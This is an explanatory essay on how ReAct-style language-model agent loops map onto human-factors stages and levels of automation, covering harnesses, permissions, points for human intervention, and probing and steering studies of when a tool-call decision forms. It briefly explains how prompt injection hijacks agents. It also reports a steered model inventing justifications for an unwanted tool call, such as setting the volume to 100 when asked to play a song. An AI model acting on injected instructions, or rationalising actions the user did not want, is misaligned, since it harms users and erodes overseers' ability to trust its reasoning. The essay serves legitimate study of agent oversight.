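# Do ReAct-style agent loops merge the stages of automation?

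## The four stages of automation and the ReAct loop

Human-factors research commonly divides automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and carrying out the choice. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree and leave the rest of the work to a person. Language-model agents, which connect a language model to tools such as a search engine or a command line, do all four kinds of work. In a common design called ReAct, from "reasoning" and "acting", the model writes some reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it has an answer or has finished the job. Because one model writes both the reasoning and the tool calls, it is unclear whether the four stages stay separate inside the loop, and at what point a person should supervise the agent.

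### Stages and levels

The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) defines automation as a device or system that takes over all or part of a function that a person used to perform. Automation can therefore be partial. Researchers had for some time ranked automated systems on a single scale from fully manual to fully autonomous, but a single scale can't represent a system that is highly automated in one respect and barely automated in another.

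Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by sorting the functions a machine can take over into four classes:

- Information acquisition: sensing and collecting data.
- Information analysis: working out what the data mean, for instance by combining several readings into a prediction.
- Decision selection: choosing among possible courses of action.
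- Action implementation: carrying out the chosen one.

Each class has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic, so describing a system takes four settings instead of the old ladder's one. The model was meant to help designers decide what to automate and how far. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted them to judge a proposed design first by how well people perform when working with it, then by factors such as the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision.

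The most familiar scale of automation levels has ten points. The National Research Council printed it two years before the four-stage model appeared and commented that it best fits the choice of decisions and actions, and that information needs a separate scale.

| Level | How computer and person divide the decision |
|---|---|
| 10 | The computer decides and acts alone, and ignores the person |
| 9 | The computer acts, and reports only if it chooses to |
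| 8 | The computer acts, and reports if the person asks |
| 7 | The computer acts, and always reports afterwards |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the person vetoes in time |
| 5 | The computer acts on its suggestion once the person approves |
| 4 | The computer suggests one course of action |
| 3 | The computer cuts the options down to a few |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options |
| 1 | The computer gives no help |

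Suppose a controller's radar display highlights two aircraft that may come too close to each other and greys out the others. It computes the time until the two aircraft meet from their positions, headings and speeds, and converts that time into a priority score. Acquisition and analysis are largely automatic. Decision selection is at level 1 because the display doesn't propose anything. The controller works out that one aircraft should climb and tells the pilot by radio, so the action is manual too.

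A designer can change one of these settings without changing the others. If the display also recommends a clearance, which is an instruction to a pilot, decision selection rises to level 4 and the other stages stay the same. The controller may still speak the clearance, or may send it over a data link with a single keystroke, which automates the action but not the decision.

The National Research Council noted limits to this independence. Its scale for action implementation had only two values, manual and automatic. The choice between them existed only at the lower levels of decision selection, because at higher levels the machine carries out its own choice. The top half of the ten-point scale therefore already combines deciding and acting. The council also acknowledged that gathering information and choosing actions feed back into each other, in people as much as in machines, and treated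 them separately for convenience in design.

Separating the stages is very useful when risks differ. When a computer hands an aircraft over to the next controller, the result is easy to predict and little can go wrong. A clearance that a computer sends to the cockpit has less certain effects, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly. The National Research Council recommended lower levels of automation for decisions with uncertain effects. A designer can follow that advice only if the system has a stage boundary, a point where one stage ends and the next begins, so that the two stages can run at different levels. These boundaries are easy to find at a controller's workstation because the stages use separate equipment, such as the screen and the radio.

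### Tokens, tool calls and the harness

A language model has no such equipment inside it. It reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software first converts the prompt, which is all the text the model receives, into a sequence of tokens, each an integer that points to an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model then produces new tokens one at a time, each depending on those before it, and software turns them back into text. The model produces both its reasoning and its requests for actions, such as deleting a file, in this way.

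Such a request is a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. Writing the call does not execute it. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's current documentation for its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer specifies which operations exist and what form their inputs take. The model determines when to call them and with what arguments, and other software executes them.

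That other software is the harness. In the usual arrangement it works as follows:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request together with a list of available tools.
2. The model's response ends either with a message for the user or with one or more tool calls.
3. If there are calls, the harness runs them and collects the results, which are the observations.
4. The harness sends everything back, the original request and the model's own output included, with the observations added at the end.
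5. The model continues from there, and the cycle repeats until a response contains no tool call.

Bolin explains that Codex normally forms each new prompt by adding text to the end of the old one, which stays unchanged. Each request is stateless, so the model's only context is what the harness sends. This includes the model's earlier reasoning, which passes back and forth in encrypted form. When the text nears the model's context limit, the harness replaces it with a shorter version.

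The harness also handles permissions. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network. It adds to the prompt a description of these restrictions and instructions on when to ask the user before running a command. Asking first is level 5 on the ten-point scale. The sandbox does not cover tools from other sources, which have to enforce their own limits.

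Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers. With these tools, the model can search, read the results and search again several times before the developer's program receives anything, so that program usually cannot inspect the calls before they run.

### Token, step and episode

Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* gives a simple example. A user asks an agent what the revenue would be on 150 units at $50 each, and how that compares with average monthly revenue. The agent has a calculator and a database.

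| Step | Thought | Tool call | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work out 150 times 50 first | Calculator: 150 * 50 | 7500 |
| 2 | That gives $7,500; now find the average | Database: average revenue | 5200 |

After the second observation the model writes one more thought, that $7,500 is 44% more than $5,200, and then the answer to the user.

The token is the smallest unit in this record. The words of the thoughts consist of tokens, and so do the digits and the multiplication sign in the first call. The figures 7500 and 5200 in the last column also reach the model as tokens, but the harness put them there and the model only read them. A step is one round of thought, tool call and observation, which makes it one row of the table. The episode is everything from the user's question to the final answer, here two steps and a closing message. Real ones run much longer: Bolin mentions that an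 agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user. (Both companies' documents say "turn" for roughly what "episode" means here.)

Unlike a tool call, a thought affects only the text that the model reads. The agent could do without most of its thoughts. In a second version of the revenue example on the same Anthropic page, the model writes a single thought at the start that plans both calls, makes them with no reasoning in between, and arrives at the same answer. The paper that gave the design its name is about what the thoughts add.

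### The 2022 experiments

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) starts from the standard description of an agent. At each moment the agent has a context *c*, made up of all the observations and actions so far, and a policy π(*a* | *c*) gives the probability of each possible action *a* in that context. Actions come from a set *A*, such as the moves in a game. ReAct enlarges this set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An action from *L* is a thought. It doesn't affect the environment or produce an observation, but its text is added to the context for the next choice. The agent uses the same policy to choose thoughts and other actions.

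For the main results, the researchers used PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, without training it further. They put one to six worked examples in the prompt, each written by people and containing thoughts, actions and observations, and the model continued the pattern. To find out what each part contributed, the researchers deleted parts of the examples. Deleting the thoughts left an agent that only acts, while deleting the actions and observations left a model that only reasons, a method known as chain-of-thought.

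Thoughts helped most on tasks with many actions. In ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent has to find and handle objects in a simulated household, agents were tested on 134 games that had not served as examples. ReAct succeeded in 71% of them, and acting without thoughts in 45%. Both figures are the best of six trials with different prompts, so they overstate typical performance; ReAct averaged 57%. But even the worst ReAct trial, at 48%, beat the best one without thoughts. The agents that only acted failed to break goals into smaller ones or lost track of where things were. On WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that matches an instruction, the success rate was 40.0% for ReAct, 30.1% for acting without thoughts, and 59.6% for human experts.

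The results on factual questions were less clear. HotpotQA's questions require information from two or more Wikipedia articles, which ReAct could search. ReAct scored 27.4, against 25.7 for acting alone and 29.4 for reasoning alone, so the model did slightly better without looking anything up. On Fever, where the model judges whether Wikipedia supports a claim, ReAct did better, scoring 60.9 against 56.3 for reasoning alone. Yao and colleagues read 200 HotpotQA records by hand to see why. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% for reasoning alone, including cases where the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. Yao and colleagues attribute the extra reasoning errors to the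 fixed alternation of thought, action and observation, which made the model's reasoning less flexible.

On the household and shopping tasks, thoughts and actions did not alternate in a fixed pattern. The model determined where thoughts appeared, and many actions had none directly before them. A step in such a record may therefore contain only an action and its result.

Yao and colleagues also claimed that ReAct helps with oversight, because a person can read the thoughts to see the basis for an action and edit them to correct the agent. The success rates show that a model acts better when it writes thoughts, but they do not test the claim about oversight, because writing thoughts could improve a model's actions even if the text did not accurately describe how it chose them.

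### What has changed since

Developers no longer rely on a few examples in a prompt. Anthropic has trained Claude on thousands of successful records of tool use, in the exact call formats it publishes for common jobs such as running commands and editing files. Reasoning between tool calls is now standard. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, it is automatic on every model that supports adaptive mode, in which the model determines when and how long it reasons. On several of the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, developers cannot switch reasoning off.

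The thoughts have also become harder to see. In 2022 they were plain text in the record. Anthropic now never returns the raw reasoning. A developer can get a summary written by a different model, but on the current models this is off by default. The developer has to send the reasoning blocks back unaltered with each tool result. Before a tool call, some models also write short updates on the latest findings and the next step for the person watching, which are separate from the reasoning.

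The 2026 loop therefore has the same structure as the one in the 2022 paper, but its model is better trained and less of the model's reasoning is visible. A designer applying the four-stage model of automation would look for four separate settings, but the harness has only one visible division, between writing a tool call and running it. Before that point, a single model generates everything as one stream of tokens, from reading the last observation to naming the next tool. Can the stages still be automated to different levels?

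## What the loop's design merges and what it keeps apart

The claim that a ReAct loop collapses the four stages can mean three different things:

- Overlap in time: the agent works on two stages at once, or moves back and forth between them, so that no moment marks the end of one and the start of the next.
- A shared mechanism: one component does the work of several stages.
- Tied levels: a designer cannot change the level of one stage without also changing the level of another.

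Tied levels are easiest to state with a vector. Write a system's settings as (ℓ₁, ℓ₂, ℓ₃, ℓ₄), one level each for acquisition, analysis, decision and action. If every version of the system that a designer could build has ℓ₂ = ℓ₃, then analysis and decision are one stage for design purposes, and the designer has three settings instead of four. If all four entries must be equal, the old single scale from manual to autonomous is enough. (The equals sign is a little loose, since information stages need a scale of their own. It means that fixing one entry fixes the other.)

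A designer would lose the boundary they need between stages only if the stages' levels of automation were tied together. When Parasuraman and colleagues proposed the four stages, they called the model a simplification and wrote that the stages of most tasks depend on each other and overlap in time. They added that the stages could also be seen as coordinated in cycles of perception and action, instead of a strict sequence from stimulus to response. A ReAct loop is a cycle of that kind with part of it written down, so its back-and-forth doesn't contradict their model.

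A system can have high levels of automation in all four stages without those levels being tied together. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) describes agentic systems as raising automation to high levels in all four stages at once, and predicts that this configuration places the heaviest burden on a supervisor. That description fits many products, but the levels are tied only if the designer cannot choose a different combination.

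### One policy for words and tools

The case for a shared mechanism is strong, and it follows from how researchers define these agents. In the notation of Yao and colleagues, the context at time *t* is

*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ),

where each *o* is an observation and each *a* an action. One policy, π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ), covers the whole enlarged set *A* ∪ *L* of tool actions and language. After a thought *â*ₜ from *L*, the context grows by the thought alone: *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, *â*ₜ). After an action from *A*, it grows by the action and an observation. Where the researchers did not fix the places for thoughts, π also determined which of the two came next.

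Later work often writes the step in two parts. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the model receives a goal *g* and an observation *o*₁, and then

*y*₁ ~ π(· | *g*, *o*₁),  *a*₁ ~ π(· | *g*, *o*₁, *y*₁),  *o*₂ = *T*(*o*₁, *a*₁).

The sign ~ means "sampled from", *y*₁ is the reasoning, and *T* is the environment's response. This looks like analysis followed by decision. But the product rule of probability allows the same split for any two things that a model writes one after the other:

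π(*y*, *a* | *g*, *o*) = π(*y* | *g*, *o*) · π(*a* | *g*, *o*, *y*).

The split between reasoning and tool call shows the order of the text but doesn't show where the choice happens. The reasoning may already contain the choice, so that the tool call only copies it, or the call may depend very little on the reasoning.

*Klear-AgentForge* (2025) gives the formulas for single tokens. If *H*ₜ is the history so far, the probability of a text of *n* tokens is the product

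∏ *P*_θ(*w*ᵢ | *H*ₜ, *w*₁…*w*ᵢ₋₁),

and the probability of calling tool *f* with *m* arguments is

*P*_θ(*f* | *H*ₜ) · ∏ *P*_θ(argⱼ | *H*ₜ, *f*, arg₁…argⱼ₋₁).

Both lines use the same model parameters, θ. The formula for the call does show some order within a decision, since the model names the tool and then fills in the arguments, each depending on what came before.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than five hundred works, uses the same kind of union, with a set of text outputs and a set of actions under one policy. Special markers in the output usually show where an action begins and ends. The model writes these markers too, so the mechanism that produces both its thinking and its tool calls also produces the boundary between them.

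ReAct also leaves out part of what human-factors researchers mean by decision selection. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) divides an agent's planning into proposing actions, evaluating them and selecting one to execute. ReAct reasons once and then generates an action "without evaluation or selection stages". It usually has only one proposal to show a person, so it can't support levels 2 and 3 of the ten-point scale, where the computer lists the options or narrows them to a few. The same paper describes Tree of Thoughts, in which a model proposes several lines of reasoning and scores them, and a search procedure picks among them. A person could choose from that list, so ReAct lacks options because of its simple cycle, not because it uses a language model.

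Some tool calls have no thought before them. Anthropic notes that on some models a developer can force one, and the response then starts with the call. The model must still somehow connect the request to the tool, but the record contains no written analysis of that step.

### What stays outside the model

A single mechanism can still have separate controls on its inputs and outputs. *EnvACE* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the policy produces actions and the environment supplies observations. The model can write that a file exists, but in an ordinary loop the harness reports whether it does.

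The loop also separates writing a command from executing it. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that environments execute a command only after the model ends it with an end-of-sequence token. In the guide's training method, that last token therefore receives the reward for the command's result, and every earlier token receives zero. For supervision, this means a half-written command to delete a file has no effect. When the command is complete, generation stops and the harness can run, refuse or hold it.

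Designers can change where these boundaries fall. *EnvACE* trains a model to simulate the environment by predicting what a tool would return, which the paper calls rehearsal. The agent can then simulate several candidate actions and execute only the most promising one in the real environment. A simulated result looks like an observation but adds no new information, so it functions as analysis. In programmatic tool calling, which *ProgAgent* (2026) compares with direct calls, the model writes code that runs the tools and prints only selected outputs. This can remove the pause between calls.

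Where the pause exists, the harness can apply different rules to different tools. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* gives the example of a shop's assistant that may read and write its records of past conversations, but may only read the list of goods for sale and its own code. Similarly, a harness could run every search automatically and ask a person before every payment. That would put ℓ₁ near the top of its scale and hold payments at level 5, without changing the model.

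Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. They consider one agent, with a fixed model, set of tools and computer, that is asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. They sketch five versions of the work, in which the user is an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. As operator, the user plans the research and opens the sources while the agent suggests search queries and summarises on request. As collaborator, the user hands over the reading and summarising but keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis. The same model can therefore work at different levels for different functions. The five versions are illustrations, so they show that these settings are conceivable but not how well people would work with them.

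Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier see much less separation. Their security essay, *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025), mainly argues that a language model processes all its input in the same way, with no mechanism to mark some tokens as trusted instructions and others as data. An attacker can therefore place instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page may follow them, an attack called prompt injection.

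Their argument limits what the outside source of observations can guarantee. A faulty radar signal can cause a wrong prediction, but it cannot make a display issue a clearance if the display lacks that function. In an agent loop, by contrast, a tool result can change what the agent tries to do next. The designer can still set different levels of automation for acquisition and action, but a high level for acquisition is riskier when the same model also makes the decisions.

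### A refund, line by line

Suppose a customer writes that a shop charged twice for order 4417 and asks for the extra payment back. The shop's agent has one tool that lists charges and another that issues refunds.

| Line | What happens | Source | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thought: "I need to see the charges on this order." | Model | A decision about what to look up |
| 2 | Call: list charges for order 4417 | Model | Acquisition by purpose, action by form |
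| 3 | Observation: charge A, $62.00 at 10:02; charge B, $62.00 at 10:03 | Harness | Acquisition |
| 4 | Thought: "Same amount, a minute apart. B is a duplicate, so I'll refund it." | Model | Analysis and decision |
| 5 | Call: refund charge B, $62.00 | Model | Decision |
| 6 | The refund tool runs and the money moves | Harness | Action |
| 7 | Observation: refund accepted | Harness | Acquisition |
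| 8 | Message: "I have refunded $62.00." | Model | Unclear; action, if telling the customer counts |

The harness's lines are easy to label, but most of the model's are not. Line 2 is an action in ReAct's formal sense, because it comes from *A* and goes to the environment, but its purpose is to get information. In Yao and colleagues' Wikipedia experiments, the agent had three actions. One searched for a page and returned its first five sentences, one found the next sentence containing a given string, and one submitted the final answer. The first two only read text, so nearly everything the agent did on those tasks was, by purpose, information acquisition.

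Zhang and colleagues sort such actions by whether they acquire information or modify the state of the environment. By that rule, line 2 is acquisition and line 5 proposes an action. This agrees with the four-stage model, which counts moving a sensor to scan a scene as part of acquisition. Line 1 then also belongs to acquisition, because it is the choice of where to point the sensor.

The rule works only if the designer knows what each tool does. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* classifies a Wikipedia database as part of the agent's memory or part of its environment according to who controls it. The public site is external because other people can change it, while an offline copy that only the agent can write to may count as memory. Likewise, running code is internal reasoning in the agent's own virtual environment but an external action on an outside machine, so the same command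 can be analysis in one installation and action in another. Raghavan and Schneier note that a model can check the form of a tool call but not its meaning, and that a tool described as submitting a database query might instead send the database to an attacker. The designer therefore cannot classify a call as reading or writing from its wording alone.

Line 4 is harder to label. A reader can split it at the word "so" into analysis and decision, but if the shop always refunds duplicates, calling B a duplicate practically settles the decision, and the second half adds nothing. If the model skips the thought, line 5 combines both stages, because the argument "charge B" implies that B is the extra payment without giving a reason.

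### Do only analysis and decision merge?

The trace suggests a narrower claim, that analysis and decision share one level of automation (ℓ₂ = ℓ₃) while acquisition and action keep their own settings. This is close to right within a single step. The harness can intervene before a search or a refund runs, but not within line 4, where the model goes from reading the charges to choosing a remedy. No permission setting makes the model stop after it identifies a duplicate charge.

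Over a whole episode, analysis and decision can still run at different levels of automation. If the shop removed the refund tool and had the agent write a report on the charges, analysis would be almost fully automatic, but a clerk would read the report and decide what to do. One of the collaborator arrangements that Feng and colleagues sketch splits the work in a similar way.

It is hard to hold each stage at its own level in an agent loop. The radar display could compute a priority score but could not produce a clearance, so its decision stage had to stay at level 1. A language model that can write a report can also add a recommendation such as "I would refund B", which raises decision selection from level 1 to level 4 without anyone changing a setting. The shop can instruct the model to leave recommendations out, but then the level depends on the model's compliance, and a report can also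 favour one outcome through what it mentions first. Combining manual analysis with an automatic decision has the same problem. A clerk can tell the agent that B is a duplicate and let it choose the remedy, but the agent will also read the charges and may reach a different conclusion.

Developers can control part of the decision more firmly. In the formula from *Klear-AgentForge*, a tool call is a choice of tool, *f*, followed by a choice of arguments. A developer who offers a single tool and forces a call has already chosen *f*, and the model only fills in the arguments. If a shop's software took the refund amount from the charge itself, the model would choose only which charge to refund. The program enforces this division of choices, which an instruction to the model cannot do.

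The levels of automation for analysis and decision are tied within a step unless someone restructures the agent, but a designer can separate them across steps by ending the agent's work before the choice. The tie is also a matter of degree. An instruction not to make recommendations may be good enough for a shop that can tolerate an occasional unwanted one, but it might not be for a hospital.

### The older dispute over stages and levels

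All of this assumes that stages and levels are a useful way to describe automation, which human-factors researchers disputed before language-model agents existed. David Kaber called for more detailed accounts of how people respond to each level in a position paper, and the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted much of a special issue to replies. Kaber later summarised the replies in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (2019) and tried to fit them into one design process.

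Several of the replies object to assigning a function to one party. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues proposed "coactive design", in which designers decide what to automate based on how people and machines depend on each other in joint work. In the refund example, a clerk who approves line 5 depends on the agent having found the right charges in line 3, so "decision at level 5" describes only part of the clerk's situation. Naikar argued that levels record who does what and miss how work shifts over time, and that the useful information is who *can* do what. Miller accepted that discrete levels reveal some causes of good and bad performance but thought they leave out details a designer needs, such as how the parties negotiate over a task.

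The most complete rejection is by Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They examined a meta-analysis of 18 studies that had found regular effects of automation on performance, workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on). Only four of the studies had participants who were not students. Most of the correlations were zero in those four studies and in Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator. Automation had a large effect on the operators' situation awareness, but none on their routine performance or workload. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that levels might predict how students perform simple laboratory tasks but have little predictive value for complex work.

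Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation report on airlines that had based written policies on a fixed ladder of automation levels. Pilots selected the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features independently and in many combinations, and several airlines dropped the ladder. This example counts against a single scale but tends to support separate settings. Jamieson and Skraaning considered replacing the ladder with several, one for each stage, but feared that researchers would end up describing individual cases, with no general predictions for designers.

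*Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) defends the model that Wickens helped to create. The reply centres on the "degree of automation", a single quantity that combines stages and levels, and on its trade-off. A higher degree brings greater benefits when the machine works and greater problems when it fails, according to slides on a NASA site. The slides use two stages instead of four, and propose making the machine's workings more transparent to reduce the problems. Wickens argued that both simplifying and elaborating the model could answer some of Kaber's concerns, thereby conceding that the 2000 version is not final.

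Even the model's defenders therefore treat the number of stages as open to revision, and an agent design that gives three usable settings instead of four would not seriously undermine the theory. The critics' evidence mostly concerns whether a system's levels predict how well people perform with it. Their doubts are a good reason not to infer from "payments at level 5" that the person approving payments will catch the wrong ones, since establishing that requires studies of people approving payments.

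### Observe, orient, decide, act

Writers on AI agents more often use the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide and act), which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed for fighter pilots. Its parts resemble the four stages of automation, with "orient" in place of analysis. But Boyd's scheme describes how one pilot or agent keeps responding to a changing situation. It has no levels of automation, so it can't be used to show that a machine does half of the deciding.

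In *Beyond Static Responses*, Haase and Pokutta (2025) use the loop to rank language-model systems by complexity. A model that answers a single prompt only acts. Memory lets it observe, goals let it orient, and tools and planning let it decide, which completes the loop. In their email example, the simplest system summarises a message on demand, while a complete agent watches the inbox, resolves calendar conflicts and starts follow-ups without a prompt.

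In this ranking, the phases are abilities that a developer adds one at a time, but they may not be separate parts once the system runs. In a ReAct agent, the same model orients and decides. Haase and Pokutta also count writing any text as acting, whereas a thought in a ReAct loop has no outside effect. Their scheme and the four-stage model would label line 4 of the refund differently.

Raghavan and Schneier use the same loop to sort attacks. They assign prompt injection to observing, poisoned training data to orienting, corrupted goals to deciding and hijacked tool calls to acting. They also note that every tool has its own OODA loop, and that these loops nest and interleave. A search is one action for the agent, but the search service may itself read the request, interpret it, choose sources and return them. A label such as "acquisition" therefore applies to a line only relative to a chosen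 system, here the shop's agent, and a designer has to choose that system before setting any levels.

### What an intervention point needs

A stage boundary shows a designer where two levels of automation could differ. An intervention point is a place where a person can see what is coming, judge it, and stop or change it before it takes effect. Either can exist without the other. The harness may pass a call to a tool within milliseconds, with nothing on a screen, so a person has no chance to intervene at the boundary between decision and action. A person may also stop an agent in the middle of a thought, where no stage ends.

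The next action must be visible to the person overseeing it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person can independently see into the loop. A tool call is easier to see than a thought, because the harness needs the full call to run it, while a provider can withhold the reasoning. The person must also be able to find the relevant line in the agent's records, which Mitchell and colleagues describe as dense, long and spread over several components, some of which can change or disappear.

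A person can prevent an action only by stepping in before it takes effect. In the refund example, that means before line 6. For a search that sends private data to an outside server, it means before the search, even though the search counts as information acquisition. The person also needs enough time, and agents produce intermediate steps faster than their users can meaningfully review them. Someone who wants to influence the choice of tool, and not just block the result, may need to step in even earlier, since the model's internal activations could settle on a tool before any text mentions it.

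The person's intervention must change what happens. If the harness enforces a refusal, refusing line 5 stops that refund, but the model can still propose another way to the same end, such as store credit. Changing a thought is less certain to work, because the probability of an action, π(*a* | *g*, *o*, *y*), may hardly vary with the reasoning *y*.

Finally, a person must be able to judge the action. Suppose order 4417 went out in two parcels and the shop correctly billed $62.00 for each, so the refund is a mistake. A clerk who sees only "refund charge B, $62.00" has a visible proposal, enough time and a working refuse button, but no reason to press it. The agent's record doesn't mention the two parcels, because the agent didn't look up the shipments. Mitchell and colleagues write that this kind of judgement requires, at each decision point, expertise in the task, a sense of what could go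 wrong, and a current understanding of the agent's goals, plan and earlier actions. They note that governance frameworks give little attention to whether overseers can realistically meet those demands.

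## Probing experiments: when does the choice to call a tool form?

In the refund example, one sentence of the agent's reasoning contains both the finding that charge B is a duplicate and the choice to refund it. The text doesn't show when that choice formed. The model may have made it while still reading the charges, and the sentence only reports it, or the choice may have formed as the model wrote. If it always formed at one particular token, that token would be a stage boundary between analysis and decision, and a much finer one than the harness provides. Researchers have looked for such a point in the numbers a model computes before producing each token.

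### Probes, AUROC and steering

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, a few dozen in the models discussed here. Each layer produces a list of numbers for the token, called an activation, which also carries information from earlier tokens. In a small model such as Qwen3.5-4B, the list has 2,560 entries. The activation at the last token of the prompt is especially useful because the model uses it to compute the first token of its response.

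A probe is a simple classifier that looks for one piece of information in an activation *x*. It usually multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum to a probability:

*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ).

To build a probe for tool use, researchers run the model on many prompts, save the activation at one layer and one token, and label each prompt by whether the model went on to call a tool. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is high for the prompts that led to calls and low for the rest. The researchers must then test the probe on new prompts because, as *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) explains, a probe with 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples fits its training data perfectly whether or not there is any signal. Retraining on shuffled labels gives a second check by showing how well the same procedure scores when there is no signal.

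The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random prompt that led to a call gets a higher *p* than a random prompt that didn't. Suppose *p* is 0.9 and 0.4 for two prompts that led to calls, and 0.6 and 0.2 for two that didn't. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Accuracy is less informative when one outcome is rare. If an agent acts 13% of the time, a classifier that always predicts inaction is 87% accurate.

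A high AUROC shows that the activation contains information about the coming choice, but the model may not use that information. Activation steering tests whether changing the activation changes the choice. Researchers average the activations of prompts that led to calls (μ₊) and of prompts that didn't (μ₋), take the difference *v* = μ₊ − μ₋, and add a multiple of it while the model runs:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*.

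A positive α pushes towards a call and a negative one pushes away from it.

### A choice that a probe can read before the reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used both methods to ask whether reasoning models think before they choose. They studied Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two open models that write out their reasoning before they respond, on two benchmarks. When2Call gives the model a request and a set of tools, which may be empty. The right response is a tool call in about 57% of cases. In the rest, it is a direct answer, a question about missing details, or a statement that the tools can't help. The second benchmark, from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), mixes simple requests that a tool can satisfy with requests that fit none of the tools. They classified every outcome as a tool call or no tool call, and trained separate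 probes at nine positions, from just before the first reasoning token to the first token after the reasoning.

Before the model had written any reasoning, the best probe predicted the eventual choice with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. The score then dropped, reaching its lowest point about 5% of the way into the reasoning, and rose to almost 1 by the end. The probe's predictions at the start and end matched more than 80% of the time, though some of that agreement would occur by chance, since there are only two options.

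Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip reflects uncertainty that the reasoning introduces. It could also be a measurement problem. Every prompt ends at the same kind of token, but 5% of the way into the reasoning each response is in the middle of a different sentence, which may make the same information harder for a simple probe to find.

For the steering tests, the researchers took 100 new prompts for each direction, model and benchmark. At the strongest setting, the vector changed the model's choice this often:

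| Model and benchmark | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no choices, so the effect isn't just a result of disturbing the model. The researchers computed the steering vector from activations before the reasoning, but applied it both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. The flips therefore show that the vector affects the choice, but not that the choice was complete before the first word. The same vector induced Qwen3-4B to call a tool on 62% of When2Call prompts with reasoning and 29% without it. If the choice had been complete before the reasoning began, switching the reasoning off should have made little difference.

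The researchers also had two other language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compare the reasoning with and without steering. When steering induced a call in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the two judges agreed on a description in 58 cases. In 53 of these, they found that the model had invented support for the call, such as a default value or a wish the user hadn't expressed. In the other five, they found that it had acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds. Suppressing a call mostly made the reasoning longer and more hesitant. The judges knew which response was steered and in which direction, which could have influenced their labels.

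### "Play Baby Shark"

In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark", and the only tool available sets the playback volume. The probe estimates a 0.16 probability that the model will call the tool. Without steering, the model writes in its reasoning that the tool can change the volume but can't play a song, and it replies that it can't help.

With α = 12, the reasoning begins in much the same way, identifying the volume tool and noting that the user asked for music, not a volume change. It then shifts to the possibility that the available function may be the one to use. It concludes that the correct action is to set the volume to 100, and the model makes that call.

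Both versions of the reasoning include the fact that rules out the call. Steering left that fact in place but changed the decision, which the model then justified with a weak argument. A supervisor who read only the first half of the steered reasoning would expect a refusal. The tool call is a better guide here, because setting the volume to 100 is an obviously odd response to a request for a song, and the harness could still hold the call. However, the researchers created this mismatch on purpose, so the example doesn't show how often, in ordinary use, a model argues for a choice it has already made.

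### What the prompt already gives away

A person could have predicted the original refusal just by comparing the request with the single tool on offer, without looking inside the model. This is a serious problem for claims that the choice forms early. Some When2Call prompts come with no tools, and a probe that detected only an empty tool list would be right about all of them before the model had chosen anything. Similarly, if models tend to call a calculator for long sums and answer short ones directly, a probe that detects how easy the sum is will predict the call.

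Researchers can check for this with a text-only baseline, a second classifier trained on the prompt's words instead of the model's activations. A common version uses TF-IDF, which counts each word and gives more weight to words that are rare in the other prompts. If the baseline predicts the choice as well as the probe does, the probe's score isn't evidence that the model has chosen. Esakkiraja and colleagues don't report a text-only baseline.

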